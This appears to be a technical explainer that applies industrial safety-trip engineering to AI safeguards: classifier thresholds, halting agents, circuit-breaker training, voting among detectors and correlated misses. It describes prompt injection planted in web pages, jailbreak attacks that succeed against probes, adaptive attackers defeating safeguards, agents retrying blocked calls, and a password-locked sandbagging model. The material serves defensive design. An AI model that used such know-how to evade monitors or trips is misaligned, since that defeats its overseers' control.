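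Users complained within a day. *It blocked us at 'hello'* (2026) collects reports of blocks on harmless messages, on edits to a security architect's résumé, and on the word "cancer", which an immunologist found was treated as a biosecurity risk. Complaints are poor evidence of how often blocks happen, because users don't report the requests that go through, but they are useful for finding systematic failures. A classifier that blocks the word "cancer" once will probably block it for every oncologist, so one complaint is enough reason to add the case to the test set.

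Anthropic also tried hiding some of its trips. Fable 5's safeguards at first intervened in requests about developing rival AI models without telling the user. The software developer Simon Willison reproduces the company's explanation that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause very few false positives. Anthropic soon decided that this was the wrong trade-off and made the interventions visible. Fortune (2026) reported that the company apologised and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. The original reasoning applies to any trip that users can see. Each visible trip gives an attacker information about where the threshold is, so the designer may need a wider margin and have to accept more false trips.

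Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but more than Opus 5 had. Anthropic kept a wider margin because the new model was better at cyberattacks. Axios reported that some users could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. The current version, Fable 5.2, still sends many cybersecurity and biology requests to weaker models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

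### A different threshold for verified users

A security professional and a criminal may type the same request, so a classifier that reads only the conversation can't reliably tell them apart. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) adds information from outside the conversation. Security professionals apply with details of who they are, what work they do and how they protect their accounts. Anthropic aims to reply within seven business days, and approved users get classifiers that block less.

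Since October 2026, the programme has had three levels of access. Individuals can apply only for the first, Defense Access. Organisations can also apply for Red Team Access, or for Specialized Access, which involves a detailed review with the US government. The programme covers Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, but not Fable. Mythos 5.1 has the same underlying model as Fable 5.1 but looser safeguards, so approved users with access to it are in effect using Fable 5.1 with a higher threshold.

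The cost formula supports setting separate thresholds for customer groups with different leak rates. The agent service should stop a task when its score is at least six times as common among leaks as among safe tasks. For a group of customers a tenth as likely to cause a leak, the score would have to be sixty times as common before a trip was worthwhile. If everyone had the same threshold, a low-risk group would have many false trips, and stopping its tasks would prevent very little harm.

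Verification has its own drawbacks. Someone who steals an approved account also gets its looser threshold. Anthropic has given Defense Access users until 15 December to adopt phishing-resistant logins. It also requires data retention by default so that it can look for misuse, and some customers will dislike this. People who need help with a security problem today may not be able to wait a week for approval.

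The agent service would gain less from verifying its customers, because most of its leaks start with instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page, and an honest customer's agent can read that page as easily as anyone else's. The service could instead set a lower threshold for tasks that have opened pages from unknown sites and a higher one for tasks that have used only the customer's own files.

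## What the trip does when it fires

When a score crosses the threshold, something has to stop the agent. In a plant, the final element, usually a valve, does this job. Engineers start designing it by asking what the valve will do if it receives no command.

### Stopping when the signal disappears

Most trips act by removing power. A spring closes the petrol tank's shut-off valve whenever the current stops, so a broken cable or a power cut has the same effect as a trip. Engineers call this de-energise to trip. *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026) applies the same principle to sensors, where a transmitter that finds an internal fault can send a reading outside its valid range to show that the reading should not be trusted.

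The drawback is more false trips, because a blown fuse now stops the plant. The principle also can't cover safe actions that need power, such as starting a fire pump.

The agent service's specification requires a trip when a score is missing. To meet this requirement, the gateway could hold each call until it receives a permit showing that the call scored below the threshold. If the gateway sent every call unless it received a stop message from the scoring software, a lost stop message would let the call through. Each permit should name one call and expire quickly, or an old permit could release a later call.

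### Why valves fail

A shut-off valve may stay open for a year, in contact with the process fluid, and then have to close within seconds. Electronics can run self-tests during operation, but the surest way to test a valve is to close it. According to Lundteigen, self-tests detect 80–99% of dangerous faults in controllers, 70–90% in sensors and often none in shutdown valves.

*Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* (Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, 2021) gives a rate of 2.3 hidden dangerous failures per million hours for shutdown valves, mostly from Norwegian offshore platforms. SINTEF's *Reliability Data for Safety Instrumented Systems* (2010) gives 0.3 for a pressure transmitter. With yearly tests, the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is about 0.010 for the valve and 0.0013 for the transmitter, so the valve is nearly eight times as likely to fail on a demand.

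The final element is not the largest contributor to a trip's PFD in every plant. Engineers often quote a split from IEC 61508 that assigns 35% of the PFD to the sensor, 15% to the logic solver and 50% to the final element. In *Sources of Mistakes in PFD Calculations for Safety-Related Loop Typicals*, Dupont, Litz and Netter checked this split against 2003 to 2005 records from more than 30 process companies and found that sensors contributed the most. The valves also performed at least 42 times better than standard failure rates predicted. Many of those rates came from offshore platforms, where vibration and corrosion are worse.

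An internal-state trip is also weakest at its sensor, since a probe may miss several demands in 100 and halting code doesn't seize up. But the code can still fail in much the same ways as a valve. Ottermo and colleagues attribute 45% of dangerous valve failures to valves that don't close, 40% to valves that close too late and 15% to valves that leak when closed. The software equivalents could be a tool running in a separate process that never receives the halt command, a halt that arrives after the user has read the text, and a gateway that blocks web requests while the agent can still send email. These faults are systematic, so developers need to test the halt on every route out of the system.

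### Restarting after a trip

Machinery safety has a more detailed version of the rule that a plant stays in its safe state until someone resets the trip. The *Manual reset function* clause of the standard EN ISO 13849-1 requires the reset to be a separate and deliberate action, and allows it only when all the safeguards are working. The reset must not start the machine by itself. Restarting takes another command, so someone who resets the trip without checking the machine has not yet started it.

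The standard also requires the reset to act on a falling edge, according to PLCnext's *Implementation of safety requirements from applicable standards*. The reset takes effect when the operator releases the button, so a taped-down button can't keep resetting the trip.

Manual resets can also cause problems. On the Kenexis podcast, Marszal describes an ice storm in Ohio that froze every manual reset in place, and he discusses cases where an automatic reset is less hazardous.

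Agent software can easily break the rule by accident, because it often retries failed tool calls. If the gateway reports a blocked call as an ordinary error, the agent may reword the request and send it again. If the probe misses 1 attempt in 100 and the misses are independent, at least one of ten attempts will get through about 10% of the time, which is ten times the permitted miss rate. A blocked call should therefore suspend the task, and the control that resumes it should be out of reach of the agent's tools.

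### Five ways to stop a model

| Action | What it prevents | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Halt generation | The rest of the answer | Text the user has already seen, and earlier tool calls |
| Withhold the output | The whole answer | Earlier answers, and tool calls made while preparing this one |
| Block one tool call | That call | Earlier calls, and any planted instructions the agent has read |
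| Hand over to a weaker model | Further help from the stronger model | What the stronger model has already written, which the user can build on |
| Escalate to a person | Nothing, unless the task waits for a decision | Everything the agent did before the person looked |

Halting and withholding differ mainly in when the user sees the text. If a model writes 50 tokens a second and the trip fires at token 400, a user who watches the answer appear has already been reading it for eight seconds. Deleting it from the screen doesn't help if the user's software has saved a copy. Withholding a 1,000-token answer until the check finishes avoids this, but the user waits 20 seconds for the first word.

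A short delay may be enough. In the earlier example of smoothing, the score crossed the threshold at the fifth harmful token. If the software held back the latest 20 tokens, the user would wait less than half a second and see none of the harmful ones. The delay wouldn't help with an answer that became dangerous gradually over several paragraphs.

Handing over to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5, works better for questions than for agent tasks. The user still gets an answer, and a biology student's question may not need the stronger model. But a weaker model that takes over an agent's task also receives the planted instructions, and it may be more likely to follow them.

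Escalation counts as a trip only if the agent has to wait for the reviewer. Otherwise it is just an alarm.

### Halfway through a database migration

Suppose an online shop asks the agent to move its customer records to a new database. The agent copies the records, then switches the shop's ten servers to the new database one by one. After the fourth server, the trip fires falsely because the agent has opened a file of database passwords.

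If the agent halts, four servers record orders in the new database and six in the old one. A customer who changes an address on one server may see the old address on another. The two sets of records differ more with every order. Halting during the copying would have been much safer, because the shop would still have been using the old database.

Plants have the same problem. Lundteigen points out that some chemical processes have to continue until a reaction is complete, a nuclear plant has to keep its cooling running, and an aircraft has to fly on to an airport. If no state is safe in every situation, Lundteigen advises choosing the one that suits the most critical operating mode.

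The shop needs all ten servers on the same database, but the agent shouldn't move them, because the trip may have fired correctly and the agent may be following an attacker's instructions. A better final element is an ordinary script, written and tested before the task begins, that switches the four servers back and carries over their new orders. The safe state in the service's specification would then also require that a recovery script has returned any half-changed data to a consistent state.

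Databases already provide a small version of this. A transaction is a group of changes that take effect together or not at all, and if the connection drops partway, the database discards them. Like the spring on the valve, this rollback needs no command. It can't undo emails, payments or anything else outside the database, so an agent should leave those until last.

### When an accurate warning makes things worse

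A trip could undo one step and let the agent try again, which sounds gentler than stopping the task. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested this with a small language model that predicted whether the task would fail, with an AUROC of 0.94. The model read the text of the agent's steps rather than activations. When the predicted chance of failure passed 60%, the software either undid the latest action or left it in place and added a warning.

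The table shows the share of tasks that succeeded without intervention and with the undo method, before any correction for overconfident predictions.

| Agent's model | Multi-step questions (HotPotQA) | Assistant tasks (GAIA) | Simulated housework (ALFWorld) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57% → 53% | 19% → 15% | 6% → 8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70% → 70% | 34% → 23% | 15% → 16% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64% → 38% | 47% → 13% | 16% → 17% |

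An intervention can rescue a task that would have failed or ruin one that would have succeeded. Let p be the failure rate without intervention, r the share of failing tasks that the intervention rescues, and d the share of successful tasks that it ruins. Then

change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d

which is positive only if p > d/(r + d). In a pilot of 50 housework tasks, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so intervening would help only if more than 82% of tasks failed anyway. About 89% did, and the formula gives a gain of 4.5 percentage points. Part of d may be chance, because an agent that succeeds one time in ten could easily fail on a second run without any interference.

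A better detector would not have helped much. On HotPotQA, even intervening only in runs that were going to fail would have gained just 4 to 8 points. Qwen-3-8B succeeded in 51% of runs with the detector and in 49% when it was interrupted equally often at random. Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, where the agent often abandoned a correct answer and began an unnecessary search.

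These experiments measured finished tasks, but a safety trip is meant to prevent harm, and some lost work is acceptable. If a task ends without leaking a key, the trip has succeeded, even if the customer has to start again. The experiments' result matters more when the trip lets the agent continue, as it does when it blocks only one call. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks with and without the intervention. The agent service could use such a pilot to measure how often the trip ruins harmless work. But only one task in 20,000 leaks a key, so the service would have to stage leaks to test whether the trip prevents them.

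### Circuit-breaker training

In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) built the interruption into the model's weights. Their method, representation rerouting, uses two sets of text. The harmful set contains dangerous requests and answers that a model without safety training wrote. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound dangerous.

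Llama 3 8B, one of the two small open models the researchers trained, already refused many harmful requests, so they made two changes to the training data. They removed the requests from some harmful examples and kept the answers, so that training reached the activations that appear once a refusal has failed. They also added examples of correct refusals to the retain set. Without the refusal examples, fewer attacks succeeded but the model became less capable.

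During training, each text goes through a frozen copy of the original model and through the model in training. Let h be the original activations at a chosen layer and h′ the new ones. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

L = c₁ · max(0, cos(h, h′)) + c₂ · ‖h − h′‖

The first term applies to harmful text. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so training turns the new activations away from the ones that produced the harmful answer. Because of the maximum, turning them past a right angle does not lower this term any further. The second term applies to retained text and penalises any distance between the new activations and the old.

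The weights change over the T training steps. At step t,

c₁ = α(1 − t/2T) and c₂ = α·t/2T

For Llama 3, α was 10 and T was 150, so c₁ fell from 10 to 5 while c₂ rose from 0 to 5. Training first disrupts the harmful activations and then increasingly protects the other activations. Training took 20 minutes on one GPU.

When an attack gets past the refusals, the trained model may start a harmful answer but soon lapses into meaningless text. Zou and colleagues also trained probes on the same data and set their thresholds so that they refused about as many harmless prompts as the trained model did. The probes stopped an answer at the first token they flagged and replaced it with a refusal. The table gives the results for Llama 3.

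| Test | Original model | With a small neural-network probe | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, no attack | 12.4% | 5.8% | 1.2% |
| Attacks written by people | 8.3% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Attacks from another language model (TAP-T) | 17.4% | 6.2% | 2.1% |
| Optimised strings of characters (GCG) | 44.5% | 9.1% | 2.5% |
| Direct changes to the model's input vectors | 80.4% | 12.2% | 9.6% |
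| Harmless prompts refused | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.2% |

Over a wider set of ten tests, average attack success fell from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3 and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral 7B. Llama 3's score on knowledge and reasoning tests barely changed, from 68.8 to 68.3. However, refusals of harmless prompts nearly tripled (last row of the table). The comparison also favors the probes, because the attackers did not know about them or try to evade them.

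To test agents, Zou and colleagues wrote 100 requests for harmful tool calls and forced the model to begin its reply with the tool's name. Compliance fell from 82% to 14%. Meaningless text is a reasonable safe state for a chatbot, but an agent that breaks down while moving a shop's orders between databases leaves some orders in each.

*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) notes that later attacks got past circuit breakers. Newer defences add to circuit breakers or use a separate detector. *D-Judge* (2026) rewrites the model's replies, without changing their meaning, so that automated attackers can't use them to improve the next attempt. Five attacks that unfold over several messages succeeded on average 45.6% of the time with no defence, 17.0% with circuit breakers, 10.7% with D-Judge and 3.0% with both.

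*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes a detector that compares activations across several layers and tokens. An attacker who knew everything about the detector, including its threshold, succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computation. *NeuroArmor* (2026) intervenes only when a prompt's activations differ too much from those of safer versions of the same prompt, but it still has difficulty with harmless prompts that look suspicious.

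### Is circuit-breaker training a trip?

Like a trip, a circuit breaker acts when a condition is met. The model's activations stay close to those of the original model on ordinary text but diverge from them on harmful text. When Zou and colleagues gave the model the opening of a harmful answer, the activations began to diverge as it processed that opening, before it generated any text.

After a trip, the model also still has the dangerous ability, just as a tank still holds its petrol. The Reference-Grafting experiments used a model whose ability on multiple-choice questions was locked unless the prompt contained a password. After circuit-breaker training, several methods that had unlocked the ability no longer worked, but the password still restored nearly full accuracy. Removing the weights added in that training also brought back the earlier, weaker lock.

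However, circuit breakers lack the separate parts of a trip and give no signal to log, so the agent service couldn't count how often they acted or loosen them for verified customers. The closest equivalent in a plant is a reaction that slows down as it heats up. Such a reaction makes the process safer, but it has no trip point to set or instrument to test. Both also have an advantage over a trip, because they don't depend on a cable that can break or a monitor that can crash.

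For reliability calculations, it makes more sense to treat circuit breakers as part of the process design, where they reduce the number of demands on the trip. If they stopped 40 of the service's 50 monthly leaks, a separate probe would face 10 demands and could meet the target of 0.5 leaks with a PFD of 0.05. The remaining leaks might be harder to detect, so developers would have to measure the probe's miss rate on those.

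Zou and colleagues also suggest a way to combine the two designs. Since the breakdown is visible in the activations, a probe could detect it, stop the garbled text and tell the user why. The operator would then have a threshold and a log, although the probe would detect the safeguard's response rather than the danger.

### When the monitor itself is down

Under the permit design, a crash of the scoring software stops every outgoing call. This is safe for a single call but may not be best for the whole service. The service starts about 1,370 tasks an hour, and the expected number of leaks among them would be 0.07. At the earlier costs of $50,000 for a leak and $15 for a false trip, letting everything through would cost about $3,400 an hour, and stopping every task would cost about $20,500.

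The calculation assumes that leaks are no more common during an outage than at other times. They could be far more common if an attacker caused the outage, and at six times the usual rate, stopping becomes the better choice. Even at the usual rate, continuing is defensible only if somebody starts a repair at once.

Marszal points out on the Kenexis podcast that a plant with a faulty trip may do better to move to a different operating state than to shut down. In the agent service, agents could continue to read files and draft documents while the gateway queues any call that would leave the customer's systems. Once the scoring software is working again, it can score the queued calls. Most tasks would then be delayed instead of being stopped by a false trip.

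The gateway also has to detect the outage. Missing permits reveal a crash, but frozen software might give every call the same low score. Plant controllers can check for this by substituting a known value for the real input. The service could likewise submit a recorded leak every minute and stop accepting permits if the leak scored low.

A chatbot has no outgoing calls to queue, but it could send all its traffic to a weaker model until the probe was working again. Users would still get answers, and an attacker who crashed the probe would reach only the weaker model, which has less dangerous knowledge.

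## Several detectors together: voting and common-cause failure

Plants often install two or three sensors where one would do, so that a single fault neither disables the trip nor sets it off. The agent service could run several detectors on each task in the same way. The benefit depends on how the service combines their votes and how often the detectors fail together.

### Voting rules

Engineers name a voting rule after the number of votes it needs. Under one-out-of-two, written 1oo2, either of two detectors can trip the system. Under 2oo2 both must agree, and under 2oo3 any two of three detectors are enough.

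Suppose each detector misses 10% of demands and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless tasks, and that their errors are independent. A 1oo2 pair misses a demand only if both detectors miss it, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. A 2oo2 pair misses it if either detector does, or 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the time. For 2oo3, at least two of the three have to miss:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

The false-alarm rates follow in the same way. The last two columns apply them to the service's 50 leaks and 1,000,000 tasks a month.

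| Rule | Demands missed | False alarms | Leaks a month | False trips a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 10% | 0.1% | 5 | 1,000 |
| 1oo2 | 1% | 0.2% | 0.5 | 2,000 |
| 2oo2 | 19% | 0.0001% | 9.5 | 1 |
| 2oo3 | 2.8% | 0.0003% | 1.4 | 3 |

The service allows 0.5 leaks and 1,000 false trips. A 1oo2 pair meets the limit on leaks but causes twice the permitted false trips. The 2oo3 group lets through too many leaks, but it causes so few false trips that the developers could lower every threshold. If lowering them cut each detector's miss rate to 5% and raised its false alarm rate to 1%, the group would let through 0.36 leaks and cause about 300 false trips, which meets both limits. Developers should therefore choose the voting rule and the thresholds together.

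A plant may use different voting rules within one trip. In a worked example from The 61508 Association, three pressure transmitters vote 2oo3, so one faulty reading can't shut the plant down. The two shut-off valves are 1oo2, because closing either one stops the flow.

### Anthropic's cascade

The two-stage system that guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 resembles a 2oo2 vote, because a miss at either stage lets the exchange through. Cunningham and colleagues set the first-stage probe's threshold low to reduce misses, so it sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. The whole system flagged 0.05% of traffic, so the second stage cleared about 99 of every 100 exchanges it received.

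The second stage doesn't count votes. It adds the logits (raw scores) of the probe and a separate classifier:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

Suppose the system flags any exchange whose weighted sum of detector scores is above zero. If the probe gives +6 and the classifier −2, the weighted sum is 2.4 and the system refuses. If the probe gives only +1, the weighted sum is −0.35 and the exchange goes through. A vote would treat these two cases alike, because it ignores how confident each detector is. But the weighted sum can't correct a confident miss by the probe, because the classifier never receives that exchange.

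The cascade's main advantage is that it uses less computation. If the extra computation for Anthropic's previous safeguards is set at 100, a single classifier that reads every exchange uses 150, a cascade of two language-model classifiers uses 27.8, and the cascade with the probe uses 3.5. In the cascade without a probe, the first stage used about 77% of the computation because it read everything. With a probe, that stage needs almost no extra computation. The cascade with the probe did not reduce refusals, since the other two new designs flagged slightly less traffic (0.038% and 0.036%).

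Cunningham and colleagues also compared combinations of detectors on recorded attacks. The probe and a classifier together let through fewer attacks than two classifiers did, and the scores within that pair were less correlated. The researchers tuned the weights on the same attacks they used for the comparison, which inflates the results, although equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe and classifier. They also report only the correlation between scores, while the number of attacks that get past both detectors depends on how often both miss the same attack. Two detectors can rank attacks differently and still miss the same ones.

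### The beta factor

Process engineers use a standard parameter, the beta factor (β), to account for coinciding failures. It is the fraction of a device's failures that also disable its redundant partner. The rate of hidden dangerous failures, λ, then splits into an independent part, (1 − β)λ, and a common part, βλ.

For a 1oo2 pair tested every T hours, the IEC 61508 formula simplifies to the following if the devices have no self-tests and repairs take no time:

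PFDavg = ((1 − β)λT)² / 3 + βλT / 2

The first term covers two separate failures in the same test interval. In the second, the common cause acts like a single device with failure rate βλ, so duplication doesn't help. With λ at 0.000001 per hour and yearly tests, λT is 0.00876. If β is 10%, then

PFDavg = 0.00002 + 0.00044 = 0.00046

About 95% of the pair's PFD comes from common causes. The pair is roughly 10 times as reliable as a single device, whose PFD is 0.0044, while two fully independent devices would be about 170 times as reliable. As a rule of thumb, a beta factor of 10% limits the benefit of a second device to a factor of ten.

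For 2oo3, the standard multiplies β by 1.5. In The 61508 Association's example, this raises the PFD of the three transmitters from 0.00024 to 0.00034.

The first term has a 3 where squaring the single device's average, λT/2, would give a 4. Both devices are most likely to be in a failed state late in the test interval, when neither has been tested recently, so their failures coincide slightly more often than simple multiplication predicts, even without a common cause. The same effect is much larger in software.

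### Beta factors from the field

IEC 61508 includes a checklist of about 40 yes-or-no questions for estimating β, on subjects such as physical separation and staff training. For sensors and final elements, the resulting estimate is always between 1% and 10%. The 61508 Association observes that engineers typically use the most conservative value without a proper evaluation. Field data suggest that even this value can be too low.

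*Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations for the research institute SINTEF. The older values in the table come from SINTEF's 2013 handbook, and such values were based mostly on expert judgement and nuclear data.

| Equipment | Hidden dangerous failures | Failures that shared a cause | New β | Older β |
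|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 12% | 5% |
| Blowdown valves | 73 | 17 | 12% | 5% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 20% | 5% |
| Pressure safety valves | 148 | 32 | 11% | 5% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 15% | 7% |
| Fire detectors | 65 | 19 | 15% | 7% |
| Process transmitters | 112 | 32 | 15% | 6% |

In the earlier example, raising β from 6% to 15% would increase the pair's PFD from 0.00029 to 0.00068.

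These values are uncertain because a few events can dominate them. Among level transmitters, 13 of 54 failures occurred in three common-cause events, which disabled nine, two and two transmitters. The simple fraction is 24%. Treating each event as the loss of one pair gives 6/47, or 13%, and a third method gives 18%. Hauge and colleagues also counted similar devices that failed together in different parts of a plant, even if neither was a backup for the other, which probably overstates β for a true redundant pair.

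A common-cause failure needs both a root cause and a coupling factor, which exposes several devices to that cause. For example, sand in the oil may wear out a valve, and two similar valves in the same pipe will wear out together. SINTEF's checklists group the causes for each type of equipment under design, environment, and operation and maintenance. The engineer judges which causes apply at the plant and how well its defences work, and a weighting procedure then adjusts the generic β. The IEC checklist is less sensitive. Several answers usually have to improve before β falls, so moving two devices further apart may not change the result.

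One defence against common-cause failure is to use different types of device, such as two level sensors that work on different physical principles. But technicians then get less practice with each type and may make more mistakes.

The beta factor works for the hardware of an internal-state trip. If the service runs the same probe on two servers, the second can take over when the first crashes, and β describes how often both crash together. But the two copies miss exactly the same leaks, so β for misses is 100%. If the detectors are different, the closest equivalent to β is the probability that the second misses a leak the first has missed. Designers have to measure this probability, because building the detectors separately doesn't make their misses independent.

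### Programs written separately

In N-version programming, separate teams each write a version of the same program, and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs. The method assumes that the teams make different mistakes.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities, working separately from the same specification, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before it was run on a million random ones. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. A later analysis found that a few kinds of fault, mainly in the geometry, caused most of these shared failures. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes the experiment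 and repeats it with AI.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had shown in theory why this happens even when the teams share nothing but the task. Some inputs are hard for everyone. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, writes the argument as a covariance. For two detectors, let m₁(x) and m₂(x) be their probabilities of missing input x. If the misses are independent for each given input, then over all inputs

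P(both miss) = E[m₁] · E[m₂] + Cov(m₁, m₂)

where E is the average over the demands. The covariance is positive whenever the inputs that are hard for one detector tend to be hard for the other.

Suppose 10% of leaks are hard and each detector misses 70% of those, but only 1 in 30 of the rest. Each detector then misses 10% overall. The probability that both miss is

0.1 × 0.7² + 0.9 × (1/30)² = 0.05

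This is five times the 1% that multiplying the averages would give, even though neither detector affects the other and they share no faulty part. Time since the last test plays the same role for a pair of valves, but the covariance there is tiny.

The covariance can also be negative. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed that deliberately different methods can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, provided the inputs that are hard for one are easy for the other.

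Ron and colleagues gave the 1986 specification to five coding-agent systems running 23 models, and had each model write the program in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance cases. In a million random tests, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Most of the faulty programs computed the circle that passes through three points, when the task needed the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the language, the model or the agent system did not reliably remove the mistake.

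Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But one program accounted for 10,469 of the roughly 18,600 failures, and a vote easily overrules one bad program. Without that program, the average was only about 173, so voting improved the rest only modestly. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Groups of three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and groups of five achieved 44%. When all the programs came from one model, the figure fell below 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt.

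### Judges and rules for agent actions

Detectors that guard agents show the same pattern. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested combinations of five detectors on 1,119 proposed agent actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. Four were judges, meaning language models that read an action and give a verdict. The fifth was a set of 174 rules that search the action's text for fixed patterns.

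Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the actions they should have blocked. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 1.1% of these actions, but both missed 5.2%. The rules missed 13.4%, but the rules and one of these judges both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

Yang converts these results into a number of equivalent layers:

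n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. Two detectors that each miss 10% and jointly miss 1% count as 2 layers. If they jointly miss 5%, they count as 1.3, and if they always miss together, they count as 1. Any two judges counted as 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rules plus one judge counted as 1.9 to 2.1. The median correlation between misses was 0.43 for pairs of judges and 0.014 for the rules paired with a judge.

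In these figures, a judge's request for human review counts as a miss. One judge asked for review on 47 of the 560 actions, so its miss rate was 9.8%, but it would be 1.4% if those requests counted as catches. Changing how requests were counted reversed five of the study's conclusions. For a trip, a request for review should count as a catch only if the action waits for the reviewer.

Using judges from different companies did not help much. When Yang added a judge from a third vendor, pairing it with one of the others gave about 1.3 layers of protection. Ghanem suggests this may be because different vendors train on overlapping public data. Yang could not separate such shared causes from ordinary difficulty, which accounted for 32% to 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on how Yang measured it.

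A detector's own accuracy was a poor guide to how much it added to a group. Yang took each group of three judges and counted the actions the group missed that an extra detector would catch. Across the four groups, the rules caught 86 and a fourth judge caught 22. Adding more rules for cloud services cut the rules' miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the added rules caught nothing that the judges had missed.

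The result for rules is encouraging but fragile. The rules missed 53% of actions from areas they were not written for. Every detector missed most of the risky commands in another research team's collection, and on that collection the rules and judges were only about halfway between full coupling and independence. Yang's statistical test also failed to establish independence. Nobody in the study was trying to evade the detectors, and an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them.

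### What correlation does to the agent service

When two detectors read the same input, their joint miss rate depends only on their separate miss rates, p₁ and p₂, and the correlation ρ between their misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Two detectors that each miss 10% of cases have a joint miss rate of 0.01 + 0.09ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. If they are independent, the service leaks 0.5 tasks a month and just meets its target. At a correlation of 0.43, the joint miss rate is 0.049 and the service leaks about 2.4 tasks a month. Yang measured that correlation on judges, not probes, so it only illustrates how much correlation could matter. The correlation between two probes, or between a probe and a judge, could be lower or higher.

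False alarms can coincide too. If they have the same correlation, the results are as follows.

| Rule | Leaks a month, independent | Leaks a month, correlated | False trips a month, independent | False trips a month, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo2 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 2,000 | 1,570 |
| 2oo2 | 9.5 | 7.6 | 1 | 430 |

Correlation between the detectors removes much of the protection the designer wanted from the voting rule, which is protection against leaks for a 1oo2 pair and against false trips for a 2oo2 pair.

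To meet the target at a correlation of 0.43, each detector could miss only about 2.3% of leaks, instead of 10%. The alternative is a second detector that fails on different leaks, even if it is worse on its own. Paired with the first detector, an independent one that missed 48% of leaks would do about as well as the correlated one that misses 10%. A pattern search for the format of the service's keys might therefore be more useful than a second probe, although it would miss a key that the agent had encoded or sent in pieces.

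### Seven safeguards under attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed studied seven safeguards against an attacker that adapts. Two were activation probes, one on a middle layer and one on an early layer. The others were a filter for improbable text, a simple statistic for unusual tokens, a separate guard model, a system prompt that encourages refusals, and a method that runs several altered copies of a prompt and takes a vote. The safeguards guarded Vicuna-7B, a small open model with weak safety training. The automated attacker tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests.

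They point out that the question of whether two safeguards fail together has three different meanings:

| What the researchers measure | How the attacker works |
|---|---|
| Whether the same harmful requests succeed against both safeguards | Writes new prompts for each safeguard |
| Whether the same prompts get past both | Sends identical prompts to both |
| How much gets through the whole system | Adapts to all the safeguards at once |

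Only the middle measurement fits the joint-miss formula. Multiplying or comparing results from separate attacks gives little information about how often both safeguards miss the same prompt, because one safeguard may catch a prompt that gets past the other.

For the measurement with separate attacks, Alotaibi and Ahmed first ran the attack several times against the model with no safeguards. Different runs succeeded on much the same requests, with an average correlation of 0.62. The correlation between two safeguards would have to exceed this null value before we could attribute their joint failures to the safeguards. Pairs that didn't include the guard model, which blocked nearly everything, had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65. The highest was only 0.026 above the null, which varied between 0.56 and 0.66 across pairs of runs.

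The two probes had the highest correlation. Much of the association between safeguards came from the requests, since allowing for how easily the unprotected model answered each one removed 71% of the average correlation. Without this null, the probes' correlation would have looked like good evidence that detectors reading the same model share blind spots. The remaining correlation could come from the mechanisms, from how the researchers chose or graded the requests, or from the attack itself. Separating these causes would require changing the guarded model while keeping the safeguards the same. A repeat on a model with stronger safety training was inconclusive because the attack succeeded too rarely to give a stable null.

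When every safeguard received identical prompts, the text filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of exactly 1, because neither blocked any of the 800 prompts. The middle-layer probe blocked 30. It had blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests in their original wording, so the attacker's changes disabled it almost completely. A designer can't judge the diversity of two detectors from their correlation if neither detects anything any more. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend scoring the unprotected model on the same prompts as a check.

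The full system also did worse than the separate results suggested. Without the guard model, 47% of the harmful requests had succeeded against all six remaining safeguards when the attacker took them on one at a time, but 57% succeeded when the attacker faced all six together. The best of the six let through 65% on its own, so the other five did help. None of the four pairs tested let through fewer requests than its better member did alone.

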